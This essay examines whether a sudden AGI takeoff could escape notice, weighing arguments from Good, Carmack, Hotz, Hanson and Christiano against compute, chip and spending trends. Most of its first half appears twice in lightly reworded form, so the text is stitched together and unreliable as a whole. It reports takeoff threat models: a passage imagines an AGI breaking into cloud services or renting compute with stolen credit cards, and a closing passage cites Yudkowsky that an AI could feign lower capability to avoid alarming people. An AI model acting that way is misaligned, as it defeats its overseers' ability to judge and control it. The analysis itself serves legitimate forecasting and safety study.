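# Could a sudden AGI takeoff happen without a visible buildup of compute, data and capital?

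## The argument that a takeoff would be seen coming

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work as well as a skilled human. Superintelligence is AI far better than human experts in nearly every field. A takeoff is the transition from AI of modest general ability to superintelligence. Writers on the future of AI have argued for decades about how long it would take. A sudden takeoff is one that lasts about a year or less.

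People usually expect a sudden takeoff to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of the research. One objection to a surprise takeoff is based on the resources needed to build AI. Developers need compute (computing power) to train a model by adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well, to run experiments, and to run the finished model (inference). They also need data for the model to learn from, and capital to pay for chips, buildings, electricity and staff. According to the objection, gathering enough of these resources to build a superintelligence would take years and be publicly visible, so the world would have time to react.

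### Good's explosion and its price

The idea of a self-feeding takeoff is usually traced to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good did not say how long this would take. An earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), explains "explosive" only as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science".

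In the less well-known budget that follows the famous passage, Good estimated that simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He doubted that backers would provide more than about £100 million, and thought even that might be hard to raise without building the machine first. But he thought that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost". The 1962 essay similarly says that going from the intelligence of a small lizard to that of a baby takes many times the expense, while going from there to the baby Newton takes only "a further small percentage increase in cost".

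Someone who doubts that superintelligence could arrive unannounced can cite Good's figure of a hundred billion dollars, while someone who expects a sudden jump can cite the mere doubling at the end. Good noted that his cost estimate might be too high, because electronic components would run about a million times faster than neurons.

### How fast is fast

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began debating takeoff with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him defining "fast" as "a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He also expected the increase to be local, meaning that one AI would pull far ahead of everything around it. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives Yudkowsky a wider range, from a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point.

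Two people can agree about every event in a takeoff and still disagree about whether it was fast, because they measure from different starting points. A takeoff that takes many years measured from AI's first useful help with AI research could take only a few months measured from AGI. Silverton Consulting's *FAST(HARD) or Slow(soft)AGI takeoff* measures from AGI and calls anything from seconds to months "hard" and anything from years to centuries "soft".

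### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument that the world would see a takeoff coming looks like this:

1. Very capable AI needs large amounts of compute, data and capital.
2. Gathering them takes years.
3. People outside the project can see it gathering them.
4. Seeing this gives them warning in time to act.

Therefore no takeoff will catch the world unprepared.

The conclusion that a takeoff would be seen coming needs all four premises. If the first is false and a laptop is enough, there is no buildup to watch. If the resources are large but a company can rent them in a month, outsiders might notice, but they would have only a month's warning. A ten-year program inside a classified facility satisfies the first two premises and still gives outsiders no warning.

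The fourth premise, that a visible buildup would give useful warning, is the easiest to forget. Even if everybody watched the data centers go up for a decade, the warning would be of little use if nobody could tell from the outside which year's model would be the one that matters, or if people could tell but couldn't agree on what to do.

The first premise is also ambiguous. "Large" can mean large by the standards of a university laboratory or larger than anything that already exists. The argument needs the second meaning, because only new construction gives observers something new to see. If a breakthrough runs on a warehouse of chips built three years earlier, observers will see no change in the warehouse.

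### People who have argued it

John Carmack, the programmer behind *Doom* and *Quake*, started an AGI company in 2022. On the *Lex Fridman Podcast* that year, he rejected fast takeoffs for reasons close to the first two premises. He guessed that a human-level AGI would need thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) just to run, perhaps at $1,000 an hour at first. A thousand GPUs are hard to rent at short notice, he said, and "data centers take years to build". Engineers sometimes wire the network wrongly and lose a month redoing it.

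Carmack also did not think an AGI could get around this by spreading over the internet. The software would be designed around particular chips and the connections between them, and the same calculation split across a million phones might run at a thousandth of the speed. He concluded that "we actually will have time to have these debates" about safety, once there is something concrete to debate. This conclusion is the fourth premise, and he seems to take for granted the third, that outsiders can see the data centers.

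Some of Carmack's other views suggest that a takeoff might not be seen coming. In the same interview he said that AGI probably needs fewer than six further insights and some tens of thousands of lines of code, which one person could write and fit on a thumb drive, though a thief would still need the right data center. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A* he expected sufficient hardware to be "reasonably commonly available" within a decade, and said he was putting off large spending until he had found the missing ideas. If he is right about all of this, other people will have built the hardware for other purposes by the time somebody has the last insight, and the years of construction that were supposed to provide the warning will already be over. A cluster of thousands of GPUs is also small by 2026 standards, since the leading companies run many times that number.

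George Hotz, who founded the driver-assistance company comma.ai, debated Yudkowsky in August 2023. The next day, in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023), he used estimates of the world's total computing power to argue that the rise of thinking machines would be "slow and predictable". He estimated that all the world's machines have 2 zettaflops of compute (a zettaflop is 10^21 operations per second) and that all humans have 160,000, or 80,000 times as much. Machine compute would therefore have to double about 16 times to catch up. He put annual production at about 0.5 zettaflops, a quarter of the existing total, and assumed a doubling every four years, so catching up would take around 64 years. He pictured machines gradually taking over the world's work until the economy doubles every two years or so, a pace he found "very human approachable".

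Hotz's arithmetic is correct, but it compares machines with all of humanity. To speed up AI research, self-improving AI would have to outdo only the few thousand people who do that research at the frontier. Hotz's figure for humanity implies about 20 petaflops (2 × 10^16 operations per second) for each of eight billion brains. At that rate, the machines' 2 zettaflops in 2023 already matched 100,000 brains, a tiny share of humanity but many times the number of frontier researchers. Hotz's totals don't show whether anyone has the software to make that hardware do a researcher's work.

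In the debate, Hotz accepted that recursive self-improvement is possible but denied that it could run away inside a server farm. He insisted that timing matters because people need to know when to shut the machines down. Yudkowsky still disagreed about the speed but did not think the danger depended on it. He argued that a large enough gap in ability between AI and humans would be dangerous however it arose. This partly challenges the fourth premise, since it casts doubt on what people would manage to do with the extra time.

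Hanson reaches a similar conclusion to Hotz by a different argument. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argued that AI is unlikely to arrive without much warning because innovation is not very "lumpy", meaning that most progress comes from many small improvements, and big insights need a lot of small ones before they work. As evidence, he pointed to the distribution of citations among academic papers, which looks much the same in every field, and to the performance of the best locomotive at each date, which rose fairly smoothly. He granted that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo was a lump, but said it was no bigger than earlier lumps in computing.

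Hanson also said that if he were wrong and AI came all at once, in two centuries on average, each year would carry a half-percent chance of it, enough to justify preparing immediately. His 2019 forecast that human-level AI was at least a century away now looks much too long, but the point about lumpiness does not depend on that forecast.

Carmack expects people to notice the inputs, while Hanson expects them to notice weaker systems and the problems those systems cause. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, relied on the same kind of warning as Hanson in an interview with AI Impacts researchers, written up as *Rohin Shah*. He put the chance that AI would be safe without extra intervention at 90 percent, largely because he expected AI to develop gradually and researchers to fix problems as they came up. A project could hide its data centers and still release products that alert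 people, or build them openly and keep its best model secret.

Anthropic's more recent *When AI builds itself* ties self-improvement itself to the first premise. It describes the growing share of AI development that the company hands over to AI, and holds that this trend, "given enough compute", points to a system that designs its own successor. If compute is strictly necessary, then self-improvement, which was supposed to outrun any buildup, also depends on one. Anthropic does not conclude that a takeoff would be seen coming. It calls recursive self-improvement avoidable and not yet here, but thinks it could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The company's compute is hardly a secret, so this worry concerns the fourth premise.

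In the interview with Carmack, Lex Fridman mentioned Tesla's self-driving program and DeepMind's work inside Google as two technical routes to machines that learn many tasks. Outsiders could follow both for years, so they may seem to illustrate the third premise, but Fridman was not arguing that big AI projects are easy to spot.

### Sudden and unseen are different things

A takeoff is sudden if it is short once it starts, and visible if outsiders could detect the growth in compute, data and capital beforehand. A takeoff can be both. In Good's figures, a project spends years raising and spending a hundred billion dollars, which nobody could miss, and then one more doubling of the budget makes the machine more capable than any human. If the money and chips for that doubling were already at hand, the last step could take weeks. A takeoff could also be slow and hidden, for example if a state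 ran a secret program that improved gradually over twenty years.

Carmack conflates when the first AGI arrives with how quickly superintelligence follows. The time it takes to build data centers delays the first AGI and gives the world some years of notice that somebody is trying to build it. It slows the step from AGI to superintelligence only if that step needs more data centers. If it needs ten times the hardware, construction sets the pace and a takeoff within a year looks very hard. If better software on the same chips is enough, construction doesn't limit the pace. I suspect most of the disagreement about takeoff speed is over whether this step needs more hardware, more than over whether AI is expensive.

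## The argument that a takeoff would be seen coming

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work as well as a skilled human. Superintelligence is AI far better than human experts in nearly every field. A takeoff is the transition from AI of modest general ability to superintelligence, and writers on the future of AI have argued for decades about how long it would take. A sudden takeoff is one that lasts about a year or less.

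People usually imagine a sudden takeoff happening through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of the research. One objection to this happening by surprise is based on the resources needed to build AI. Developers need compute (computing power) to train a model by adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well, to run experiments, and to run the finished model (inference). They also need data for the model to learn from and capital to pay for chips, buildings, electricity and staff. According to the objection, gathering enough of these to build a superintelligence would take years and happen in plain view, so the world would have time to react.

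### Good's explosion and its price

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of a self-feeding takeoff in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good did not say how long this would take. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he had explained "explosive" only as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science".

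In a less well-known budget after the famous passage, Good estimated that simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He doubted that backers would provide more than about £100 million, and thought even that might be hard to raise without building the machine first. But he thought the last step would be cheap, because engineers who could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence could probably build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost". Similarly, in the 1962 essay, going from the intelligence of a small lizard to that of a baby takes many times the expense, while going from there to the baby Newton takes only "a further small percentage increase in cost".

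Someone who doubts that superintelligence could arrive unannounced can cite Good's figure of a hundred billion dollars, while someone who expects a sudden jump can cite the mere doubling at the end. Good noted that his cost estimate might be too high, because electronic components would run about a million times faster than neurons.

### How fast is fast

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began debating takeoff with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky defining "fast" as "a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He also expected the takeoff to be local, with one AI pulling far ahead of everything around it. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* attributes a wider range to Yudkowsky, from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts measuring.

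Two people can agree about every event and still disagree about whether a takeoff was fast, because they may measure it from different starting points. Measured from when AI first gives useful help with AI research, a takeoff could take many years. Measured from AGI, the same history could contain a takeoff of a few months. Silverton Consulting's *FAST(HARD) or Slow(soft)AGI takeoff* measures from AGI and calls a takeoff "hard" if it takes seconds to months and "soft" if it takes years to centuries.

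### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument that the world would see a takeoff coming looks like this:

1. Very capable AI needs large amounts of compute, data and capital.
2. Gathering them takes years.
3. People outside the project can see it gathering them.
4. Seeing this gives them warning in time to act.

Therefore no takeoff will catch the world unprepared.

The conclusion needs all four premises. If a laptop is enough for a takeoff, there is no buildup to see. If a takeoff needs large resources but a company can rent them in a month, outsiders might notice, but they would have only a month's warning. A ten-year program inside a classified facility would satisfy the first two premises, but outsiders would still learn nothing from it.

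The fourth premise, that a visible buildup would give useful warning, is the easiest to forget. It would fail if everybody watched data centers go up for a decade but nobody could tell from the outside which year's model would start the takeoff. It would also fail if people could tell but couldn't agree on what to do.

The first premise is also ambiguous. "Large" can mean large by the standards of a university laboratory or larger than anything that already exists. The argument works only with the second meaning, because only new construction gives observers something new to see. If a breakthrough ran on a warehouse of chips built three years earlier, observers would see no change in the warehouse.

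### People who have argued it

John Carmack, the programmer behind *Doom* and *Quake*, started an AGI company in 2022. That year, in the *John Carmack* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he rejected fast takeoffs for reasons close to the first two premises. He guessed that a human-level AGI would need thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) just to run, perhaps at $1,000 an hour at first. He said that a thousand GPUs are hard to rent at short notice, that "data centers take years to build", and that engineers sometimes wire the network wrongly and lose a month redoing it.

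Carmack also did not think an AGI could get around this by spreading over the internet. Its designers would fit the software to particular chips and the connections between them, and the same calculation might run at a thousandth of the speed if it were split across a million phones. From this he concluded that "we actually will have time to have these debates" about safety, once there is something concrete to debate. That is the fourth premise. He seems to take for granted the third premise, that outsiders can see the data centers.

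Some of Carmack's other views suggest that a takeoff might not be seen coming. In the same interview he said that AGI probably needs fewer than six further insights and tens of thousands of lines of code, which one person could write and fit on a thumb drive. He added that a thief would still need the right data center. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A* he expected sufficient hardware to be "reasonably commonly available" within a decade, and said he was putting off large spending until he had found the missing ideas. If he is right about all this, other people may have built the hardware for other purposes by the time somebody has the last insight, and the years of construction that were supposed to provide the warning will already be over. Thousands of GPUs is also a small cluster by 2026 standards; the leading companies run many times that number.

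George Hotz, who founded the driver-assistance company comma.ai, argued from the world's total computing power that the rise of thinking machines would be "slow and predictable". He made the argument in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023), written the day after their August 2023 debate. He estimated that all the world's machines have 2 zettaflops of compute (a zettaflop is 10^21 operations per second) and all humans have 160,000, or 80,000 times as much. Machine compute would have to double about 16 times to match that. He put production at about 0.5 zettaflops a year, a quarter of the existing machine total, and so assumed a doubling every four years. At that rate, matching humans would take around 64 years. He pictured machines gradually taking over the world's work, until the economy doubles every two years or so, a pace he found "very human approachable".

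Hotz's arithmetic is correct, but it compares all machines with all of humanity. To speed up AI research, self-improving AI would have to outdo only the comparatively few people who do that research at the frontier. Hotz's figure for humanity implies about 20 petaflops (2 × 10^16 operations per second) for each of eight billion brains. At that rate, the machines' 2 zettaflops already matched 100,000 brains in 2023, which is a tiny share of humanity but would be a great many AI researchers. Hotz's totals don't show whether anyone has the software to make that hardware do researchers' work.

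In the debate, Hotz accepted that recursive self-improvement is possible. He denied that it could run away inside a server farm, and insisted that timing matters because it determines when people should shut the machines down. Yudkowsky still disagreed about the speed but did not think the danger depended on it. He thought a large enough gap in ability between AI and humans would be dangerous however it came about. His argument is partly an objection to the fourth premise, since it casts doubt on what people would manage to do with the extra time.

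Hanson reaches a conclusion similar to Hotz's by a different argument. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argued that AI is unlikely to arrive without much warning because innovation is not very "lumpy". Most progress, he said, comes from many small improvements, and big insights need many small ones before they work. As evidence, he cited the distribution of citations among academic papers, which looks much the same in every field, and the performance of the best locomotives, which improved fairly smoothly over time. He granted that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo was a lump, but said it was consistent with earlier lumps in computing.

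Hanson also said that if he were wrong and AI came all at once, in two centuries on average, the chance each year would be half a percent, which would be enough to justify preparing immediately. His 2019 forecast that human-level AI was at least a century away looks much too long now, but his point about lumpiness does not depend on it.

Carmack's argument relies on the inputs for warning, while Hanson expects people to notice concrete signs of trouble in the AI systems themselves. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, relied on the same kind of warning as Hanson in an interview with AI Impacts researchers, written up as *Rohin Shah*. Shah put the chance that AI would be safe without extra intervention at 90 percent, largely because he expected gradual development and expected researchers to fix problems as they came up. Either kind of warning could occur without the other, since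 a project could hide its data centers and still release products that put everyone on alert, or build in the open and keep its best model private.

A more recent statement ties self-improvement to the first premise. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of AI development over to AI, and argues that this trend, "given enough compute", points to a system that designs its own successor. If that condition is strict, self-improvement also needs a buildup of compute, though it was supposed to happen without one. But seeing a buildup does not help an institution that is unprepared, and Anthropic says that recursive self-improvement, while not inevitable and not yet here, could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

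In the interview with Carmack, Lex Fridman mentioned Tesla's self-driving program and DeepMind's work inside Google together, as two technical routes toward general learning. He was not arguing that big AI projects are easy to spot, although outsiders could follow both for years, which makes them tempting examples of the third premise.

### Sudden and unseen are different things

A takeoff can be sudden, meaning that it is short once it starts, even if outsiders could detect the growth in compute, data and capital beforehand. On Good's figures, a project would spend years raising and spending a hundred billion dollars, which nobody could miss, and then one more doubling of the budget would take the machine past every human. If the money and chips for that doubling were already at hand, the last step could be quick. A takeoff could also be slow and hidden, for example if a state ran a secret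 program that improved gradually for twenty years.

Carmack's argument does not separate the arrival of the first AGI from the later step from AGI to superintelligence. The time it takes to build a data center delays the first AGI, which gives the world some years of notice that somebody is trying to build one. It slows the later step only if that step needs more data centers. If the step needs ten times the hardware, it can go no faster than construction, and a takeoff within a year looks very hard. Construction time doesn't matter if better software on the same chips is enough. Much of the disagreement about takeoff speed is probably more about whether this step needs more hardware than about whether AI is expensive.

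### Three ways around the argument

A sudden takeoff could happen without a visible buildup if more compute, data and capital turn out to be unnecessary, if they are already in place, or if somebody hides them. Different evidence bears on each possibility.

The argument's first premise, that a takeoff requires large resources, would be false if someone found a learning method that needs so little compute that a small team could use it on ordinary equipment. Carmack's bet on a handful of insights is close to this view, although he still expected the finished system to need scale.

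Both premises can be true and a takeoff could still happen without a new buildup, if the years of gathering resources are already over. Companies have filled data centers with chips to train and sell today's models, and a new method could use those chips at once. Researchers call such a stock an overhang. In reply to Carmack, Silverton Consulting raises the possibility that an AGI could rewrite its own algorithms to run better on the hardware it has, and become superintelligent without any new chips. It could also break into cloud computing services, or rent capacity with stolen credit cards. Carmack's remarks about phones and specialized systems are a decent answer to an AI that spreads itself over random machines, but a weaker answer to one that takes over a data center full of the chips it already runs on.

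Concealment is an objection only to the third premise. Silverton Consulting lists the difficulty of buying AI hardware in secret among the main reasons to expect a slow takeoff, and that seems right for very large purchases. But a project can also hide how it uses its chips. A company could move half its servers from serving customers to automated research without any change visible from outside the building.

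### Visible to whom

The "people outside the project" in the third premise see very different things. The public sees products and headlines. Specialists can follow research papers, chip orders and test results. Governments can demand records and send spies. Company staff are technically insiders, but most do not make the decisions, and they may be the only people who could warn everyone else about an unreleased model.

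In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), Dean Ball compares the public to a bystander watching two sports cars pass, one at 200 miles per hour and the other, a few minutes later, at 300. Anyone in the car feels an enormous difference, and a motorsport enthusiast knows that the second speed is close to a record, but the bystander may notice little. AI progress that goes from very fast to historically fast could look just as unremarkable to the public. Vernor Vinge similarly wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that the event "may still be a great surprise".

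Experts might not see a takeoff coming either. Good complained that the computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Bowden was well placed to follow the hardware, but Good thought he had missed what such a machine would do next.

Company staff have different expectations. Severin Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, drew on interviews with 25 AI researchers and reported that those at the top companies worry most about automating their own jobs. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, seems "less wild" to people at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind than to everyone else, because many of them expect something like it, one of its co-authors told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez. He also said that security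 staff at such companies assume the Chinese Communist Party has probably penetrated them already. If the security staff are right, a foreign government could learn of a breakthrough before the company's customers do, and perhaps before the company's own government does.

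## How compute, data and money have produced AI progress

The first two premises, that very capable AI needs large amounts of compute, data and capital and that gathering them takes years, describe the past decade of AI quite well but may describe the next step less well. A company that already runs a million chips needs to gather only the additional resources that step requires. So it matters how much capability each extra unit of compute adds and how quickly a company can get more compute.

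### What compute buys

A language model begins as a large set of random numbers, called parameters. During pretraining, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the next word fragment, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the right fragment a little more probable. Engineers repeat this over trillions of fragments and track progress with a number called the loss, which is high when the model predicts badly. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each fragment, so the total compute grows with both the size of the model and the amount of text.

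In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the loss L falls with compute C along a power law, L ∝ C^−0.05. Researchers call regularities like this scaling laws. With this exponent, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. Each further cut of 11 percent requires another tenfold increase in compute. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times.

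Scaling up compute also requires more data. In 2022 DeepMind's model Chinchilla beat larger models trained on too little text, and its designers concluded that parameters and text should grow in about equal proportion. By that rule, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times the parameters and ten times the text.

The link from loss to useful ability is much looser, though. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its *Trends in AI* (2026), the best score has risen steadily, by about 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came out in September 2024. Over the longer period since 2020, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year. Steady gains on the index have therefore come alongside exponential growth in compute, as the scaling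 laws would lead one to expect. But some points on the index add more usefulness than others. The 14 points that take a model from a mediocre researcher to a good one could matter far more than the 14 before them.

The supply of text is likely to limit progress sooner than the supply of chips. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, cites an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. Training a model naively on its own output can make it worse. Spending compute to make good data seems to work better, for example by having a model attempt many problems, checking the answers and training on the successful attempts. Over the past year, training stages of this kind have started to match and overtake pretraining in compute use. This changes what a buildup of data looks like, because a company that once had to collect text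 from the outside world can now make some of its data on its own servers.

How much companies pay for data is mostly unknown. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the split of research spending among staff, data and the different uses of compute as one of the biggest gaps in public knowledge, and asks AI companies to publish it. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. On these figures, Anthropic spent less than $2.9 billion on data, because the remainder also had to cover salaries and all other expenses.

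### Most research compute goes on experiments

Before the final training run that produces a released model, researchers try ideas at small and medium scale, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only 9.6 percent going to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other research work.

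To check whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu examined two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in January 2026. They estimated the number of operations used to train each released model, converted it to dollars using plausible chip prices and efficiencies, and compared the result with the disclosed totals. Final runs accounted for 22.6 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure is shaky because a single video model with a very uncertain cost makes up about 40 percent of the company's training compute. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a somewhat smaller share of operations than of spending.

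This supports the first premise, since an outsider who looks only at the price of the final training run will underestimate the cost of developing a new model by a factor of five to ten. As Denain and Wu point out, a competitor who learns what worked can skip much of the search and copy the result for a fraction of the cost.

It also means that a company can greatly increase the compute it uses for final training by diverting it from experiments. If OpenAI had stopped all its experiments in 2024 and put its whole research budget into final training, it could have used about ten times as much compute there without renting more chips. That would normally be foolish, because researchers use experiments to find out what to train, but it would be less foolish for a company that had just found out what to train.

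### How fast the inputs have grown

Because chips differ in power, Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. These estimates are based on company accounts and press reports, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the range for a given chip usually spans a factor of about two. Growth shows signs of having slowed further, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant.

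The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year (plausibly four to six), faster than the chip supply. The largest run known by mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations according to Epoch AI. Training runs can grow faster than chip sales for a while because developers use more of the available chips at once and keep them running for longer. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year, and expects them to reach nine months, the longest a run is worth continuing in practice, around 2027. Longer runs account for about a third of the scaling since 2018, so developers will then have to find that growth elsewhere or scale more slowly.

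Five companies stand out for how much compute they use. Central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) show that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's superintelligence group 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. OpenAI's data centers drew on 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, three times what it spent in 2025. Anthropic started lower and is growing faster. It spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

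These rates cannot all continue. OpenAI's computing power has been quadrupling each year while the world's total has roughly tripled, so the leading companies are taking a growing share. If two companies together held 20 percent and these rates continued, they would hold 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as the world's total. For it to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from a level already approaching $1 trillion, or almost 1 percent of world output. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI were already speeding up the economy dramatically.

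However, progress would continue even if spending slowed. If companies kept spending the same amount, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, and each new generation would do more computation per dollar. Researchers could also keep finding better methods with the chips they already had.

### Two years for a building, weeks for the chips

The second premise, that gathering the resources takes years, is clearly true of large new data centers. One that draws a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, takes about two years to build. The largest known site as of November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. The record computing capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Companies can keep up this pace because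 they start the next building long before they finish the last. The record power capacity for a single site grows more slowly, doubling about every ten months according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because newer chips do more computing per watt.

Once a building has power, filling it with working chips is much quicker. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to get delivered chips working, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks.

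A company with enough money can also rent large amounts of compute instead of building its own. Carmack said in 2022 that even a thousand GPUs were hard to rent at short notice, but in the spring of 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Its compute spending reportedly rose from $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second.

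So the second premise is true of the world and much less true of any one company. The world cannot double its chips in a quarter, but one company can double its own share, as long as somebody else is willing to give up theirs. (Whether outsiders would notice such a deal is a separate matter, and this one was front-page news in the industry.)

### Better algorithms, mostly for large models

Continued improvement in algorithms is the best hope for anyone who wants to build powerful AI cheaply. Genewein and colleagues conservatively assume that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, and cite a newer estimate of about sixfold. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. At threefold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years,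 even if chips got no cheaper. If this rate held everywhere, the first premise would weaken every year.

An earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023 may not hold for small projects. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding other innovations from the published literature still left the total under a hundredfold.

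The researchers found the missing gains when they varied the size of the models. They compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced, and the transformer's advantage grew as they added compute. Extrapolating this to the largest models, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to the transformer. So a developer with a frontier-sized budget in 2023 got thousands of times more out of each operation than one in 2012 would have, while a developer with a small budget got less than a hundred times more.

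This supports the first premise, since much of the recorded progress in algorithms was useful only to people who already had a lot of compute. It doesn't show that the next big improvement will also need a lot of compute to be useful. The result rests heavily on one innovation and on an extrapolation from much smaller experiments. And a company that already has frontier-scale hardware would get the full benefit of another innovation like the transformer.

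Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, raised a different objection in 2025, that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If a model reaches the same score with half the compute because its developers chose better text, the usual measure counts the gain as algorithmic progress. If he is right, rewriting the training code without improving the data would achieve less than the historical rate suggests. Cunningham and colleagues, however, cite 2024 research by Ho and others, who argued that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same amount of data, so data need not become the bottleneck. On either view, a lack of data is less likely to hold back a lab that can make its own good data.

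### The weaker version comes first

Even if AI needs a lot of capital, the capital may not have to arrive early. Investors might ignore AI until somebody demonstrates a machine that can do everything, and then pay for a vast expansion all at once. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued against this kind of scenario in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*.

He argues that if someone can build a valuable technology this year, someone could probably have built a slightly worse version last year. A slightly worse version of something extremely valuable is still very valuable, so people will pay for it. The money attracts competitors and investors, who look hard for improvements and fix whatever is obviously missing. By the time anyone can build the decisive version, a large industry has already formed around its predecessors, and no cheap, neglected improvement remains that would suddenly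 make AI transform the world.

Christiano turned this into a prediction about world output, which now doubles about every 25 years. He expects it to double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about a third.

Capital has moved as Christiano expected. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes a loop in which revenue pays for compute, which makes better models, which bring in more revenue. The leading companies now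 plan projects that cost more than their profits can cover, but investors have filled the gap so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to expanding compute.

Yudkowsky replied that the weaker versions may exist without having much effect. Governments can keep self-driving cars off the roads for years, so AI that could transform transport might not show up in economic statistics before something far more powerful arrives. He also argued that an AI that wanted to avoid alarming people could pretend to be less capable than it was, and that the results of a slightly worse system may not persuade a board to invest a hundred million dollars in scaling it up.

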